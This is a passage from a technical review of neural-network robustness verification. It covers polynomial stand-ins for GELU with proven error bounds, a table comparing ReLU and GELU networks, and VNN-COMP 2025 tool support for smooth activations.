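The stand-in consists of six polynomial pieces in the middle and a straight line on each side. On every piece p − q is a polynomial, so its largest value is at an end of the piece or where its derivative is zero, and standard numerical methods find those points. (The proof assumes that they find them accurately.)

The straight pieces are the lines that GELU approaches in its tails, y = 0 on the left and y = x on the right. For negative x, a standard bound on the normal distribution gives

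|GELU(x)| ≤ φ(x),

where φ is the normal density. At x = −6.65 the density is just below 10⁻¹⁰. It keeps shrinking further left, so the line y = 0 is accurate enough from there on. By the symmetry f(−x) = f(x) − x, the line y = x is equally accurate to the right of 6.65. No finite number of polynomial pieces could cover these two infinite stretches without such an argument.

The errors of single neurons then have to be carried through the network. From the second layer on, a neuron in the polynomial network receives a slightly different input from its GELU counterpart. If the two inputs are x and x − Δ, the outputs differ by

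p(x) − GELU(x − Δ) = [p(x) − GELU(x)] + [GELU(x) − GELU(x − Δ)].

The first bracket is at most the approximation error ε. The second is Δ times the slope of GELU at some point between the two inputs. If x lies in [−2, 0] and Δ in [−0.01, 0.01], that slope is between −0.129 and 0.508, so it differs from the midpoint, 0.19, by at most 0.32. The outputs therefore differ by 0.19Δ, to within 0.0032 + ε. These bounds are linear in Δ, so the verifier can pass them on to the next layer.

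The table shows proven limits on how far any output of the polynomial network can be from the original network's output. The ReLU and GELU networks have the same architecture but were trained separately.

| Network | Neurons | Polynomial degree | Proven error, ReLU | Proven error, GELU | Sampled outputs, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 96 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.000004 | −4.5 to 2.9 |
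| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 119 | 2.93 | 0.0003 | −18.9 to 25.0 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 | −40.3 to 16.7 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 1,692 | 247 | 49.08 | 0.93 | −13.9 to 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | about 3,100 | 247 | 111.40 | 18.64 | −14.7 to 20.3 |

GELU is easier to replace with a polynomial than ReLU because it is smooth. Polynomials fit ReLU's corner poorly, and the error falls slowly as the degree rises, whereas for GELU it falls very fast. SiLU is also easier to approximate than ReLU, though somewhat harder than GELU.

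Unlike Somani's LeakyReLU model, the polynomial network has a proven bound on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. If no output differs by more than e, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2e. A robustness proof for the four-layer MNIST network with GELU therefore also holds for its polynomial version if the proven margin is above about 0.0006. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the margin would have to exceed 37.3, which is more than the spread of its sampled outputs, so the bound has no practical value there. The bounds don't include the noise that encryption adds, which was at most about 0.0001 in tests on these networks.

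The experiments cover fully connected and convolutional networks with up to 10,300 neurons, but no transformers. Deeper networks would have wider proven intervals, and a polynomial needs a higher degree to fit a wider interval with the same accuracy.

### Benchmarks and tool support

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the annual competition, which had 25 benchmarks and was won by α,β-CROWN. According to their descriptions, two of the top three tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, support transformers. None of the top six tools' descriptions includes GELU, SiLU or gated units, although α,β-CROWN can bound and split GELU neurons through GenBaB. PyRAT's description gives ReLU, sigmoid and softmax as examples, and the tool is complete only for ReLU networks. The sixth-placed tool, nnenum, is designed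 for ReLU networks.

The rules may slow the move to other activations. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to choose networks that their tools can't handle. The scoring discourages unsound bounds, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. But when tools disagree, the organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false GELU bound could therefore go unnoticed on a network that happens to be robust.

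None of the work described here verifies the robustness of a complete transformer with GELU, SiLU, SwiGLU or GEGLU, even a small one. The largest transformers with robustness proofs have six layers and use ReLU, and the proofs cover changes to a single word. VNN-COMP, whose 2026 edition is scheduled for July in Lisbon, accepts benchmark proposals from outside researchers, so a small GELU or SwiGLU transformer could become a shared test for verification tools.
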